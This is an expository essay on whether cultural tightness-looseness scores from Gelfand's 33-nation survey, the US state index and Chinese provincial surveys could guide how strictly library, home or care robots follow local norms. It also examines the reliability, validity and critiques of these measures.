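# Using cultural tightness-looseness to set how strictly robots follow local norms

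## What tightness-looseness is, and why it might matter to a robot

Tightness-looseness is a measure from cross-cultural psychology of how strong a society's social norms are and how much deviance from them its members tolerate. Tight societies have stronger norms than loose ones and punish people more harshly for breaking them. Psychologists developed the measure to explain differences between peoples, but it could also be useful to people who build robots for libraries, homes or care homes, because these robots have to follow mostly unwritten rules that people take more seriously in some places than in others.

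Suppose a guide robot in a public library leads visitors to shelves, carries reserved books to their tables, and plays a chime like a phone alert when it arrives. The manufacturer sells one to a library in Singapore and one to a library in the Netherlands. The psychologist Michele Gelfand, who has led much of the modern research on tightness-looseness, lists Singapore among the tightest nations and the Netherlands among the loosest (Gelfand (2012), *Culture's Constraints*). Should the two robots behave differently? One might have a rule against chiming near readers while the other has none. Both might have the rule but differ in how much they sacrifice to follow it. Or the national difference might not matter in libraries, in which case both robots should run the same software until someone asks the readers what they prefer.

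The content of this rule seems unlikely to differ between tight and loose nations. In the 33-nation survey that Gelfand reviews, libraries, job interviews and funerals were among the situations that most restricted people's behavior in every nation. But everyday situations were stricter overall in the tight nations, so the rule's strictness could still differ.

### Norms, and how researchers came to score them

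A social norm is a shared, mostly unwritten rule about what is appropriate, required or forbidden in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts both the rule against theft and the rule about how loudly to talk in a conversation as norms. People maintain norms by reacting to breaches with anything from a look or a sharp remark to gossip, exclusion or violence.

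Definitions of social norms vary between disciplines, but according to *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2023), they share two elements: beliefs about what most people do and beliefs about what people should do. A robot with a microphone can count how many visitors silence their phones, but it is harder to tell by listening whether they think everyone should.

The anthropologist Pertti Pelto made the first systematic comparison of tight and loose societies in 1968. He rated 21 traditional societies on features such as political control, corporate ownership, theocracy and the legitimate use of force, and derived a tightness score for each. The Hutterites were among the tightest, and the !Kung of southern Africa and the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland were among the loosest. Pelto suspected that how a society made its living was related to how tight it was. According to *Differences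 Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, Raver and colleagues, 2011), he thought that tight societies had more people per square mile and depended more on crops, which take coordinated work.

None of the features just listed is a norm about how to behave in a particular situation. A theocracy that can freely use force probably has strict rules about many things, but Pelto's ratings mostly capture the means of enforcement. The reader has to infer what the rules are and which of them people care about.

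Research on the subject then largely lapsed. *On the Nature and Importance of Cultural Tightness-Looseness* (Gelfand, Nishii and Raver, 2006) revived it with a theory of modern societies that divided tightness into two components: the strength of norms (how many there are and how clear they are) and the strength of sanctioning (how little deviance people tolerate). The 33-nation survey followed in 2011, and its six-statement questionnaire produced the best-known national tightness scores.

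Tightness is easy to confuse with collectivism, meaning strong ties to one's own group. The two correlate only moderately. Gelfand describes Brazil as collectivist and loose, and Germany as individualist and tight.

### What a norm-following robot needs

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argued that robots entering human societies must conform to norms, but conceded that nobody yet had a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. In outline, a norm-following robot needs a list of norms for its setting, a degree of confidence in each, and a rule for when to comply. A setting here is the specific place and activity in which the robot works, such as one library or one hospital ward.

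The list has to be local, and this is harder than it sounds because a robot can behave well by habit. *LUDIUS* (2026) is a benchmark for household robots that gives every model the house rules in its instructions. A model that keeps a familiar rule may be following those instructions or merely doing what is customary in most houses. To distinguish the two, *LUDIUS* reversed the relevant rules in 11 episodes and tested whether models that had passed under the original rules still passed. A library robot could fail in the same way if it stayed quiet because libraries are generally quiet, and kept whispering during story time in the children's room.

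Confidence matters because the robot will often be unsure whether a norm exists or how widely it applies. In *NormGym* (2026), a program moves around a grid among other agents that follow a norm it hasn't been told. It is penalized for breaking the norm, and it must report its current best guess at the norm and how sure it is. A library robot might get its confidence from the staff, a survey of readers, or the reactions it provokes.

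The rule for when to comply is where strictness comes in. Strictness is how readily a robot gives up its task or its convenience to comply with a norm that may apply. A simple version of such a rule fits on one line. Let *p* be the robot's confidence that the norm applies here and now, *c* the cost of breaking the norm if it does apply, and *b* the cost of complying. The robot should comply when

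*p* × *c* > *b*, or equivalently when *p* > *b*/*c*.

Suppose a robot is 20% sure that the rule against chimes extends to the entrance hall, where people collect their loans. Staying silent does 1 unit of harm, because some borrowers will not notice that their book has arrived. If breaking the rule does 4 units of harm, the robot should stay silent only when it is more than 25% sure the rule applies, so it chimes. If breaking the rule does 10 units of harm, the threshold falls to 10% and the robot stays silent. These numbers are made up, but they show how two robots with the same list of rules and the same confidence can behave differently because they assign different amounts of harm to a breach.

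This also shows how a designer could misuse a tightness score. The score might seem a reason to raise *c*, because people in tight places mind breaches more, or to raise *p*, because tight places have more norms and any given action is therefore more likely to break one. Each adjustment may be defensible, but a designer who makes both from one national score, without checking what went into it, may be counting the same fact twice.

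Tests of whether robots comply with norms do not necessarily measure how strictly they follow them. *NormAct* (2026) scores whether an agent reaches its goal separately from whether it respects an unstated norm along the way, which is useful because a completed task could otherwise hide a norm violation. But every valid scenario must offer a compliant route to the goal, so the agent never has to choose between the norm and the task. The library case is harder when the borrower is wearing headphones and looking at a laptop, because the robot must either disturb the room or fail to deliver the book.

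### Four quantities in one word

The word "tight" covers four quantities, which would enter a robot's decisions at different points.

| Quantity | In the library | What it affects in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| How many norms there are | Is there a norm about chimes, about squeaking wheels, about waiting beside a reader? | The length of the list, and the chance that an unfamiliar action breaks some norm |
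| How serious a breach is (norm strength) | Does a chime earn a frown or a complaint to the staff? | The cost *c* of a breach |
| How far people agree (agreement) | What share of readers would call a chime out of place? | The confidence *p*, and how many readers to ask |
| How often people comply or punish | How many visitors silence their phones, and does anyone speak to the others? | What the robot expects of people, and what it can learn by watching them |

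Researchers have not always used "tightness" to mean the same thing. The 2006 theory combines the number and clarity of norms with sanctioning. *Norm Dynamics* and *Towards a computational model of social norms* (2018) instead use the term for how closely people follow their group's norms.

The 2011 questionnaire by Gelfand and colleagues included statements that the country has many norms, that others will strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour, and that people almost always comply. The researchers assessed agreement indirectly, by checking that people within a nation gave similar answers about how tight the nation is. This is agreement about the country in general, so two Singaporeans can both consider Singapore strict and still disagree about chimes in the entrance hall.

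Averaging these answers can mislead about a single norm, because one quantity can be high while another is low. Across whole countries the quantities perhaps mostly rise and fall together, so averaging does little harm there. *CultureForest* (2026), a test of how language models reason about cultural norms, contrasts the strict prohibition of pork in Muslim communities with the custom of eating with chopsticks in China, where a fork is sometimes acceptable, for instance in a steakhouse. Presumably almost everyone in China would agree that chopsticks are the custom, and hardly anyone would mind the fork. So agreement is high but the norm is weak, even though researchers usually class China as tight. A serving robot that treated wide agreement as a sign that a norm is strict would refuse a diner a fork. A robot that learned only from penalties could make the opposite mistake and conclude that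 there was no custom, because nobody had ever objected to forks.

*CultureForest* deals with this by rating the strictness of each norm separately. The researchers asked three language models whether it is ever acceptable to violate each norm in a given country, and called a norm strict only if all three answered no. The ratings therefore come from language models, and people who live in the culture might answer differently. But rating individual norms is right for a robot, because it has to make decisions about specific things, such as a chime or a fork.

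### Three proposals

No deployed robot is known to set its behaviour from a tightness score. The nearest robot study is probably *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019), which drew on tightness in a survey of people in China and the United States, but the participants were judging imaginary robots in written scenarios. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) converts facts such as nationality and net income into settings for a robot's behaviour, so it is a precedent for the method but not for using tightness. *Explaining disparities in robot applications among nations and regions* (Guan, Chen and colleagues) uses tightness, but to explain why some countries have more industrial robots than others. The proposals that follow are ones a robot maker might reasonably draw from the psychology, and none of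 them describes current practice.

One proposal is that robots should comply more strictly with norms in tight places and tolerate more variation in loose ones, accepting several ways of acting and not treating every departure by a visitor as an error. The 2018 computational model comes closest to supplying an argument for this, since it suggests that a person from a tight culture is more likely to do what a norm prescribes. This prediction about people would justify a robot in expecting Singaporean readers to keep quiet. To conclude that the robot itself should be stricter, we must also assume that people hold robots to the standard they apply to one another. They might instead forgive a machine that knows no better, or resent a chime from a machine more than a ringtone from a neighbour.

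Designers may also be able to survey fewer people where norms are tight. If nearly all readers would give the same answer about chimes, a handful of interviews will reveal it, whereas a divided readership takes many more. This idea has a basis in the 2006 theory, in which Gelfand and colleagues predicted that strong norms and close monitoring make individuals vary less, so that people in tight societies think and behave more alike. But that prediction was about societies and behaviour in general. The saving in interviews depends on whether the users of one building agree about one norm, and a tightness score might reflect other things besides agreement. A designer who trusted the score and interviewed five people could miss a real division of opinion and would have no way of noticing.

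Both ideas assume that the score of a country or region is a useful guide to a single setting within it. The psychologists are cautious about this. The 2006 theory predicts that tightness varies within societies by region, ethnic group and domain of life. Gelfand adds that every culture has tight and loose domains, and that whatever a country especially values may become tight, such as individual rights in the United States. Guan and colleagues base their explanation on a difference between domains, treating the young robotics industry, which still has few rules, as a loose domain within tight cultures like Singapore and Japan.

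In the robotics paper *Culture Is Not What You Think It Is* (2021), Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri object to equating culture with nation because this ignores subcultures and change over time, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. A defender of national scores could reply that a rough starting point is better than none, provided the robot moves away from it as local answers come in. That is a fair reply if the starting point is usually closer to the truth than a neutral guess, which needs to be tested with data.

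A national score could be far off for a particular community, as Israel shows. Pelto ranked the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities, among the tightest societies he rated, while the 33-nation survey put Israel as a whole among the loosest nations. The scores come from different measures taken decades apart, so they do not necessarily conflict. But if both were roughly right, a robot that started with the national score in a kibbutz care home would at first follow the residents' rules far too loosely.

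## The 33-nation study: what a country's tightness score measures

Israel scored 3.1 in the 33-nation survey, where scores ranged from 1.6 for Ukraine to 12.3 for Pakistan. Gelfand and colleagues calculated Israel's score from the answers of 194 people in Tel Aviv, Ramat Gan, Jerusalem and Petah Tikva, about half of them students. Since all four are cities, probably few of these people lived on a kibbutz. Before using such a score for a robot in a care home, designers should know what the researchers asked and how much they can learn from an average of 194 people's answers.

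### The respondents and the questionnaire

The researchers collected the data from 2000 to 2003. After discarding incomplete questionnaires, they had 6,823 respondents, or about 207 per nation. They counted Hong Kong and the two former halves of Germany separately. Nearly half of the respondents were students, most of whom took part for course credit. Collaborators recruited the rest in public waiting areas and adult education classes. The average respondent was 30 years old. In many nations, all the data came from one city.

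Respondents rated six statements about their country "as a whole", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In paraphrase, the statements were:

1. There are many social norms that people are supposed to follow.
2. It is very clear how people should act in most situations.
3. People agree about which behaviours are appropriate in most situations.
4. People have a great deal of freedom to decide how to behave.
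5. Others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately.
6. People almost always comply with social norms.

The fourth statement is scored in reverse. The third measures how much each person thinks other people agree, which may differ from how much they actually do.

People in some countries tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, or to choose extreme answers. To correct for this, the researchers measured each answer relative to that person's average answer across the whole survey. They then averaged the results by nation and multiplied by ten. Singapore's score of 10.4 means that Singaporeans rated the tightness statements about one point higher on the six-point scale than they rated the average question.

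| Nation | Where the respondents were | Respondents | Tightness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Odessa | 184 | 1.6 |
| Netherlands | Groningen | 207 | 3.3 |
| United States | Washington, DC, Maryland, Virginia | 199 | 5.1 |
| China | Beijing | 235 | 7.9 |
| Japan | Tokyo, Osaka | 246 | 8.6 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 212 | 10.4 |
| Pakistan | Hyderabad | 190 | 12.3 |

Multiplying the scores by ten makes the differences between countries look larger than they are. The Netherlands and Singapore are 7.1 apart, or 0.7 of a point on the original scale, and people within one country differ by about that much. *Across-Time Change and Variation in Cultural Tightness-Looseness* (Mandel and Realo, 2015) reports a standard deviation of 0.77 points among individual scores in a representative 2002 survey of Estonia that used the same statements. If Dutch and Singaporean answers vary about as much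 and follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Singaporean would describe a tighter country than a randomly chosen Dutch person roughly three times in four.

Gelfand and colleagues also used the survey to test the theory that tightness develops in societies that have faced more danger from crowding, disasters, disease or hostile neighbours, because they needed stronger norms to coordinate and survive. Most of the correlations fit the theory. With national wealth held constant, tightness correlates at 0.47 with vulnerability to natural disasters and at 0.41 with territorial threats since 1918. The correlation with population density in the year 1500 is 0.77, but it covers only 11 nations. Tight nations also tend to be more autocratic (0.47) and to have more restricted media. Unlike Pelto's ratings, the 2011 score is based only on answers to the six statements, so a designer can be sure that it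 does not directly count police officers or banned newspapers.

### Rating particular acts in particular places

The same respondents also rated how appropriate 12 behaviours were in each of 15 situations, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate), giving 180 ratings per person. The behaviours were arguing, eating, laughing, swearing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to music, reading a newspaper and bargaining. The situations included a library, a funeral, a bus, a workplace, a public park and one's own bedroom. Focus groups in the participating nations had first checked that the behaviours and situations could be translated and made sense locally.

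These ratings measure situational constraint, meaning how few behaviours people consider appropriate in a given kind of situation. The researchers scored each situation, such as being in a library, by averaging the ratings of all 12 behaviours there, and scored each nation by averaging its 15 situations. They adapted the method from a 1974 American study by the psychologists Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard. The two studies' American scores correlate at 0.92 for the eight situations they share, so Americans' views of which places are strict had hardly changed in about 30 years.

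Situations within a single country differ greatly in how much they constrain behaviour. In the American data, job interviews were the most constrained, followed by funerals, classrooms and libraries, while parks and bedrooms were the least. The average behaviour was 1.9 points more acceptable in a park than in a library, and 3.5 points more acceptable in one's bedroom than at a job interview, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 5. Even within the United States, a robot that moved from a library to a park would need to change its behaviour considerably.

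For the tightness score, respondents judge a whole country, including regions they may never have visited and people they know mainly from the news. For situational constraint, they judge whether a situated behaviour, meaning one behaviour in one situation, is all right, such as laughing in a library. Most people can make this second judgement from experience, and it is much closer to the information a robot needs.

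But the published measure of constraint averages the ratings for all 12 acts, which removes much of the detail that would help a robot. The library's score includes both singing and reading a newspaper, even though reading a newspaper there is presumably acceptable. The robot from the opening example needs the rating for one act, sounding a chime, which is not among the 12. The closest is probably listening to music, but the survey specified headphones. All 12 are also human acts, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether people would hold a machine to the same rules.

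### How 13% becomes 97%

Gelfand and colleagues found that nationality accounts for only 13% of the variation in people's answers on the tightness scale. This is compatible with the high reliability they found for the national averages, which is 0.97 out of a possible 1.

The 13% is an intraclass correlation: the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between groups and not within them. To calculate it, the researchers compared how much the national averages differed with how much people of the same nation differed. The resulting ratio, *F*, was 31.23. With *k* respondents per nation, the intraclass correlation is

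(*F* − 1) / (*F* + *k* − 1) = 30.23 / 237.23 ≈ 0.13, for *k* = 207.

The other 87% of the variation is between people in the same nation. Two people in Groningen may disagree about how strict the Netherlands is because they lead different lives, or because one of them misread a statement.

When the researchers average many answers, these personal differences largely cancel out, while whatever the respondents of one nation have in common remains. The reliability of an average of *k* answers is

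*k* × 0.13 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.13).

For 207 respondents this gives 26.91 / 27.78, or 0.97, and for 10 it gives 1.30 / 2.17, or about 0.60. Situational constraint has a higher intraclass correlation, 0.31, so fewer respondents are needed to reach the same reliability.

| Respondents per nation | Reliability of the average tightness score | Reliability of the average constraint score |
|---|---|---|
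| 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 207 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A reliability of 0.97 means that if the researchers had surveyed another 207 people of the same kind in each nation, the new averages would have correlated at about 0.97 with the old ones. This is good reason to believe that such respondents in Singapore describe a tighter country than those in the Netherlands do, but it doesn't help much in guessing what the next person who enters the library thinks.

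The formula shows how well an average distinguishes one nation from another. A designer also can't use the table to decide how many readers to interview about a single norm, such as whether people in one library mind a chime. That number depends on how much those readers differ about chimes, which the survey did not measure.

Constraint may have the higher intraclass correlation because each person's constraint score averages 180 ratings and their tightness score only six, which makes the constraint score less sensitive to careless answers. When the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each of the 15 situations, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.36. Nationality therefore accounts for about four times as much of the variation in some situations as in others, which makes it hard to justify applying one national correction everywhere.

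The researchers' index of agreement within nations needs the same care, because it rises with the number of statements in a scale even if people agree no better about each one. On this index, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected if people chose among the six answer options at random. The tightness scale has six statements and averages 0.85, which is equivalent to about 0.49 for a single statement. Answers to a typical statement therefore had roughly half the variance of random answers. That is real agreement, but a designer should not treat it as near consensus within a nation.

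### How closely the two measures match

Tight nations have more constrained everyday situations, as the theory predicts. The correlation between the two national measures is 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other (0.55 squared). With only 33 nations, the correlation is also uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. Because the same people supplied both sets of answers, something about the respondents in each country may also have pushed both measures in the same direction.

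One sentence in the paper states this result backwards, with more constraint in loose nations and less in tight ones. This is evidently a slip, since the sentence before it has the direction right and, according to an endnote, the researchers reversed the constraint scores so that high values mean more constraint.

The correlation of 0.55 is a first sign that a designer can, to a limited extent, use a national impression in place of judgements about actual behaviour. Someone who knew only the tightness scores of two countries could guess better than chance which has stricter buses, banks and libraries on average, but would often be wrong. The correlation does not measure how well the scores predict strictness in libraries alone, or for one act in them. Researchers repeated the behaviour ratings in 2023–24 in many more societies, which allows a closer look at single situations.

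### Norms or reputations

Gelfand and colleagues acknowledge that their samples do not represent whole nations, but note that the respondents had varied backgrounds, that different groups gave similar results, and that the scores correlate with data from representative surveys. The national scores of students and working adults correlate at 0.83, and those of women and men at 0.84. The similarity between students and working adults partly addresses the worry about students, but it does less to address the worry about cities, because both groups usually lived in the same city.

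The Estonian data provide a better check. Estonia's sample in the 33-nation study was 188 people in Tartu, 87% of them women and about half of them students. A representative survey in 2002 covered 1,582 people from farms, towns and cities, and Mandel and Realo found the same average tightness in both, before any adjustment for response habits. A single match in a small country could be luck, but it suggests that a lopsided sample need not distort a national average. However, the questionnaire in the 2002 survey did not work the same way for people aged 65 to 74 as for younger adults, so the researchers left this group out of their comparisons. This matters for robots in care homes, where most residents are even older.

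The comparison with representative surveys uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries how justifiable they find acts such as dodging a fare, taking a bribe, divorce and suicide. People in tight nations found these acts harder to justify (a correlation of −0.48). Their answers also varied less (−0.56), which is the study's most direct support for the idea that designers could interview fewer people in tight places. But bribery and divorce are very different from chimes. The lower variation may also be partly arithmetic, because answers can't differ much when most people choose the bottom of the scale.

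Other researchers doubt that the six statements measure norms. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) argues that the scores probably reflect people's unfounded stereotypes of their own nations, because the national averages for some of the statements are unrelated to what people in the same countries report about themselves. If so, the reliability of 0.97 does not answer the objection, since people across a country can share a mistaken idea of its character and report it consistently in every survey. Gelfand and colleagues do have some evidence that does not depend on self-image. Public clocks are more accurate in tight nations, with a correlation of 0.60 across 17 of them. Stereotypes can't easily explain that, though it is perhaps better evidence of punctuality than of strict norms in general. The objection applies less to the ratings of behaviours, because respondents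 were judging the acts themselves and not their compatriots.

The fourth statement, about freedom, is also a problem. A low rating is supposed to indicate tightness, but in both of the Estonian surveys that Mandel and Realo analysed, people who saw strong norms around them tended to see more freedom too, perhaps because they knew what others expected. With this statement included, Cronbach's alpha for the six answers was only 0.47 in 2002 and 0.51 in 2012. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 on this measure of internal consistency. *Cultural Tightness-Looseness*, a study of vaccination among university students in Japan, the United States and India, reports an alpha of 0.53 with the statement and 0.78 without it. National averages are more consistent, with an alpha of 0.85 in the 33-nation data, but a designer who gave this questionnaire to a dozen library users would be working with the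 noisier individual answers.

Treviño, Egri and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-country, multi-sector replication challenge to the validity of the cultural tightness-looseness*, tested the scale on business professionals, teachers and students in six countries. The six statements did not form a single dimension in any of the 18 groups, and people within a country agreed too little to justify a national average. The ranking of countries also differed substantially from the 2011 ranking. This last finding is the weakest of the three, because Russia was not in the 2011 study and two of the remaining five countries, Spain and the United States, had scored only 0.3 apart.

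Researchers still use the measure. Callaghan (2026), in *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, found that countries with higher scores had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths before vaccines arrived, and compared the scores with a separate index based on how much people's answers varied. This association suggests that the scores capture something about countries, though not necessarily what the six statements describe.

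### What a pandemic changed

A robot maker in 2026 might also worry that answers from 2000 to 2003 are out of date. The best evidence comes from *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues, 2024), which compared survey answers from before and during the pandemic, with 30,431 respondents in 43 countries. The 2019 answers came from a larger study of 57 societies, and the researchers repeated the survey in the same populations between March and July 2020. If danger makes societies tighter, the pandemic should have raised the scores, a prediction the researchers registered in advance.

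The scores instead fell slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and 35 of the 43 countries showed no significant change. Andrighetto and colleagues also asked about five specific breaches, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral and stealing shared resources, and found no consistent change in how inappropriate people considered them. People reported punishing others for bad behaviour slightly less often. A few months of danger did not make countries tighter, though the theory may still be right about danger that lasts for centuries.

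Hand-washing norms, by contrast, became stricter. The researchers listed six occasions, such as before a meal or after shaking hands, and asked on which of them people should wash their hands. The average rose from 4.07 to 4.50, with increases in 41 of the 42 countries that had usable data. It rose most for the occasions that people thought relevant to the virus.

The order of countries has stayed steady over the longer term. The 2019 scores correlate at 0.89 with those from 2000 to 2003, and the 2020 scores at 0.88. The different ranking that Treviño and colleagues found therefore seems more likely to reflect their small number of countries and different kinds of respondents than arbitrary scores. The correlations would still be high if all the countries had become tighter or looser together. Mandel and Realo could compare averages directly in Estonia, where tightness rose from 3.86 to 4.02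 on the six-point scale between 2002 and 2012. That is a small change for a decade in which the country joined the European Union and went through a financial crisis.

The age of the scores is probably a smaller problem for a robot than the fact that a single norm can change within months while the national score stays the same or moves the other way. A home robot that reminded people to wash their hands when they came in would have needed new settings in the spring of 2020, and its designer could not have learned this from the tightness scores. Norms in care homes may have changed more than the survey shows, because its respondents were mostly young people in cities, who had less to fear from the virus than care home residents.

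## The index of US states: what goes into a regional score

The American score in the 33-nation survey comes from people in Washington, DC, and two neighbouring states. A company that supplies robots to hospitals in Mississippi and shops in California might want more local figures. Harrington and Gelfand (2014), in *Tightness–looseness across the 50 united states*, calculated an index score for every state from public statistics on punishment, alcohol, religion and immigration. They did not ask residents about norms, so their scores resemble Pelto's ratings of traditional societies more than the results of the six-statement questionnaire.

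### Nine statistics, one score

Four of the nine components concern punishment: whether schools may legally hit pupils, the share of pupils they hit, the state's per-capita execution rate from 1976 to 2011, and the severity of its marijuana laws. Two concern permissiveness: how many counties ban or restrict alcohol, and whether same-sex couples can enter civil unions. Another two are the share of residents who call religion important in their daily lives and the share with no religious affiliation. The last is the share of residents born abroad, which counts as a sign of looseness.

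To put these on a common scale, Harrington and Gelfand expressed each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average state, and reversed the sign where a high figure means looseness. The score is then

50 + 20 × (the average of the nine standardised components).

An average state scores about 50, and a state one standard deviation tighter on every component would score 70.

| Tightest states | Score | Loosest states | Score |
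|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 78.9 | California | 27.4 |
| Alabama | 75.5 | Oregon | 30.1 |
| Arkansas | 75.0 | Washington | 31.1 |
| Oklahoma | 75.0 | Nevada | 33.6 |
| Tennessee | 68.8 | Maine | 34.0 |

Southern states average 63, Midwestern states 51, and Western and Northeastern states about 40. The scores are comparable only among US states, so a designer can't use them to judge whether Mississippi is tighter than Singapore.

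Each component counts equally. A yes-or-no component, such as whether schools may hit pupils, always puts the two groups of states at least two standard deviations apart, so a state that banned the practice would lose at least about 4.4 points (2 × 20 / 9), even if nothing changed in its hospitals and shops. That is roughly the distance between 22nd and 30th place.

In *Tightness-Looseness in the United States*, the thesis behind the index, Harrington (2014) checked whether the nine components belong together. A single underlying factor accounts for 46% of the variation in them. The importance of religion correlates with this factor at 0.97, and the foreign-born share at only 0.37, so the shared factor is almost the same as how religious a state is. Harrington included religion because the main American faiths set rules and punish people who break them. That is plausible, but a designer who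 used the index would largely be setting a robot's strictness by its customers' religion, and might hesitate to do so if they realized it.

### What the components could offer a robot

Makers of a robot that carries linen along a hospital corridor need to know, for instance, whether it may overtake a slow patient. For a robot that fetches goods in a shop, they need to know whether it may approach a customer who has not asked for help.

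| Component | Possible use to the robot |
|---|---|
| Schools may hit pupils; share of pupils hit | A hint of how adults discipline children, but not of whether children may play around a robot |
| Executions per resident | None |
| Severity of marijuana laws | What a shop may stock, though the robot would need the law itself |
| Counties that restrict alcohol | Whether the robot may fetch beer, though only its own county's rule matters |
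| Same-sex civil unions | Formerly, whom a hospital might treat as a patient's family |
| Importance of religion; no religious affiliation | How likely the robot is to come upon people praying |
| Foreign-born residents | How many languages and customs the robot will meet |

The foreign-born share is probably the most useful component, because patients who grew up in different countries may disagree about how close a machine should pass. But the index counts this diversity as looseness, which could mislead a robot into taking less care. If two groups on a ward have strict but conflicting norms, the robot needs to take more care.

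Some of the data are also out of date. The US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, so that component no longer separates the states as it did when the researchers built the index.

### Why laws might still track everyday strictness

The index could be informative even though it leaves out everyday behaviour. Legislators have to please voters, so people who dislike deviance in daily life will probably get stricter laws. Migration could strengthen this match between attitudes and laws, because someone who finds a strict state stifling may leave it. According to *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2020), one explanation for regional differences in psychology is that people move to places that suit them.

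Harrington and Gelfand compared the index with state averages from a consumer survey that ran from 1975 to 1998. Residents of tighter states were more in favour of enforcing all laws very strictly (a correlation of 0.49) and of letting police use any force needed to keep order (0.65). They also described themselves as more cautious (0.61). The correlation with a set of restrictive attitudes is higher, at 0.81, but this is partly circular because the set includes opposition to same-sex marriage and legal marijuana, and the index already counts state laws on both. None of these questions was about ordinary conduct, such as talking loudly in a corridor.

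Harrington also asked Harry Triandis, a psychologist who studied tightness, to rate each state from 1 (extremely loose) to 5 (extremely tight). The ratings in the thesis correlate with the index at about 0.66. This suggests that the index measures something an informed observer would call tightness. However, Triandis may have relied on the states' reputations, since he gave Oklahoma a 4 while reporting that he was not at all familiar with it.

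The evidence on crime gives a designer less reason to expect people in tight states to follow rules. Tight states imprison more of their residents (a correlation of 0.62), but once the researchers held poverty constant, tightness had no significant relationship with any of nine crime rates. The correlation was 0.04 for violent crime and 0.24 for theft. Across nations, by contrast, murder and burglary are rarer in tight countries (−0.45 and −0.47). A designer would have no good reason to assume that a shop robot will encounter fewer thieves in Alabama than in Oregon. The index gives most weight to punishment, and a state can punish harshly without its residents complying more often.

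### Chinese provinces, scored by survey

A regional score can also come from asking residents. *Mapping Cultural Tightness and Its Links to Innovation, Urbanization, and Happiness* (Chua, Huang and Jin, 2019) used the six-statement questionnaire to score 31 provinces in China. The survey covered 11,662 people over three years, an average of about 376 per province.

The Chinese results partly match the American ones. *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide* reports that norms were stronger in provinces with more disease, more chemical leaks and oil spills, and a history of occupation during the Second World War. Tight American states also have more deaths from storms and floods (0.76) and more infectious disease (0.55). But several other relationships run in opposite directions in the two countries.

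| | Tighter US states | Tighter Chinese provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Less urban (−0.51) | More urban |
| Innovation | Fewer patents per resident (−0.45) | More incremental innovation, such as patent applications |
| Well-being | Less happy (−0.61) | Happier |

In the Chinese study, Guan and colleagues name Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong among the tight places, and Guizhou and Hunan among the less tight. Harrington and Gelfand had expected cities to be looser because they offer more anonymity. A robot maker who applied this US assumption to China would give a hospital robot in Shanghai a more lenient starting point than one in rural Guizhou, although the survey suggests the opposite.

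The contrast may reflect a real difference in city life between the two countries, but some of it may come from the method, since one score is based on laws and statistics and the other on residents' opinions. Harrington recommended checking the index by giving the six-statement questionnaire to people in all 50 states. The contrast would be easier to interpret if both countries had been scored with the same measure.

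The questionnaire also has problems in China. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale and General Tightness–Looseness Scale*, tested it on 4,773 people recruited through a survey of new university students. As in Estonia, people who saw strong norms tended to see more freedom as well, so the researchers dropped the statement about freedom. They also dropped the statement that there are many norms, because it fitted poorly with the rest. A Chinese score on this shorter scale therefore doesn't directly show how long a robot's list of norms should be.

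People with higher scores on the short scale were more dutiful (0.32), controlled their impulses better (0.33), wanted more structure in their lives (0.22) and reported greater well-being (0.41). These correlations are between individuals, so they do not show that tighter provinces have more dutiful residents. Individual scores were also unstable, correlating at only 0.47 when 162 people answered again four weeks later. A statistical model sorted one half of the sample into two groups, with 38% perceiving China as looser and 62% as tighter. The groups may be two parts of a continuum, but people who live under the same national norms clearly differ in how strict they find them.

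Leng and colleagues also tested a second questionnaire, about how tight respondents find their own lives. It divided into two parts, one about clear rules and the other about punishment and disapproval. The two parts correlated at 0.49, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. This is another reason not to derive both *p* (the confidence that a norm applies) and *c* (the cost of a breach) from one overall score.

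Researchers have measured tightness less at scales smaller than the state. According to Wilson and Calanchini (2026), studies have compared nations, American states, Chinese provinces, nonindustrial societies and social subgroups in Estonia. Harrington cites one comparison of cities, in which people in Boston described a significantly tighter culture than people in San Francisco. Massachusetts also scores slightly higher than California on the state index, so this comparison doesn't show that a city can differ from its state. Harrington and Gelfand suggest that New Orleans may be looser than the rest of Louisiana, which is a tight state, and that Orange County may be tighter than the rest of California, which is a loose one, but they did not measure either place.

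### Strict with women, lenient with men

Giving a state a single score also assumes that its norms bind everyone about equally. Qin, Chua and colleagues (2023), in *Gender bias in cultural tightness across the 50 US states*, tested this with 15,425 people (about 309 per state) on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They rewrote the six statements as comparisons, such as whether women in the respondent's state have many more social norms to follow than men do, and kept the six-point scale.

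The state averages had a mean of 3.85, above the scale's midpoint of 3.50, which suggests that people generally see women as more constrained. Some of this gap could come from respondents tending to agree with survey statements. That tendency is less likely to explain the differences between states, which were similar in two survey rounds 14 months apart (a correlation of 0.86). The respondents were younger and more educated than the general population, so the exact averages may be inaccurate.

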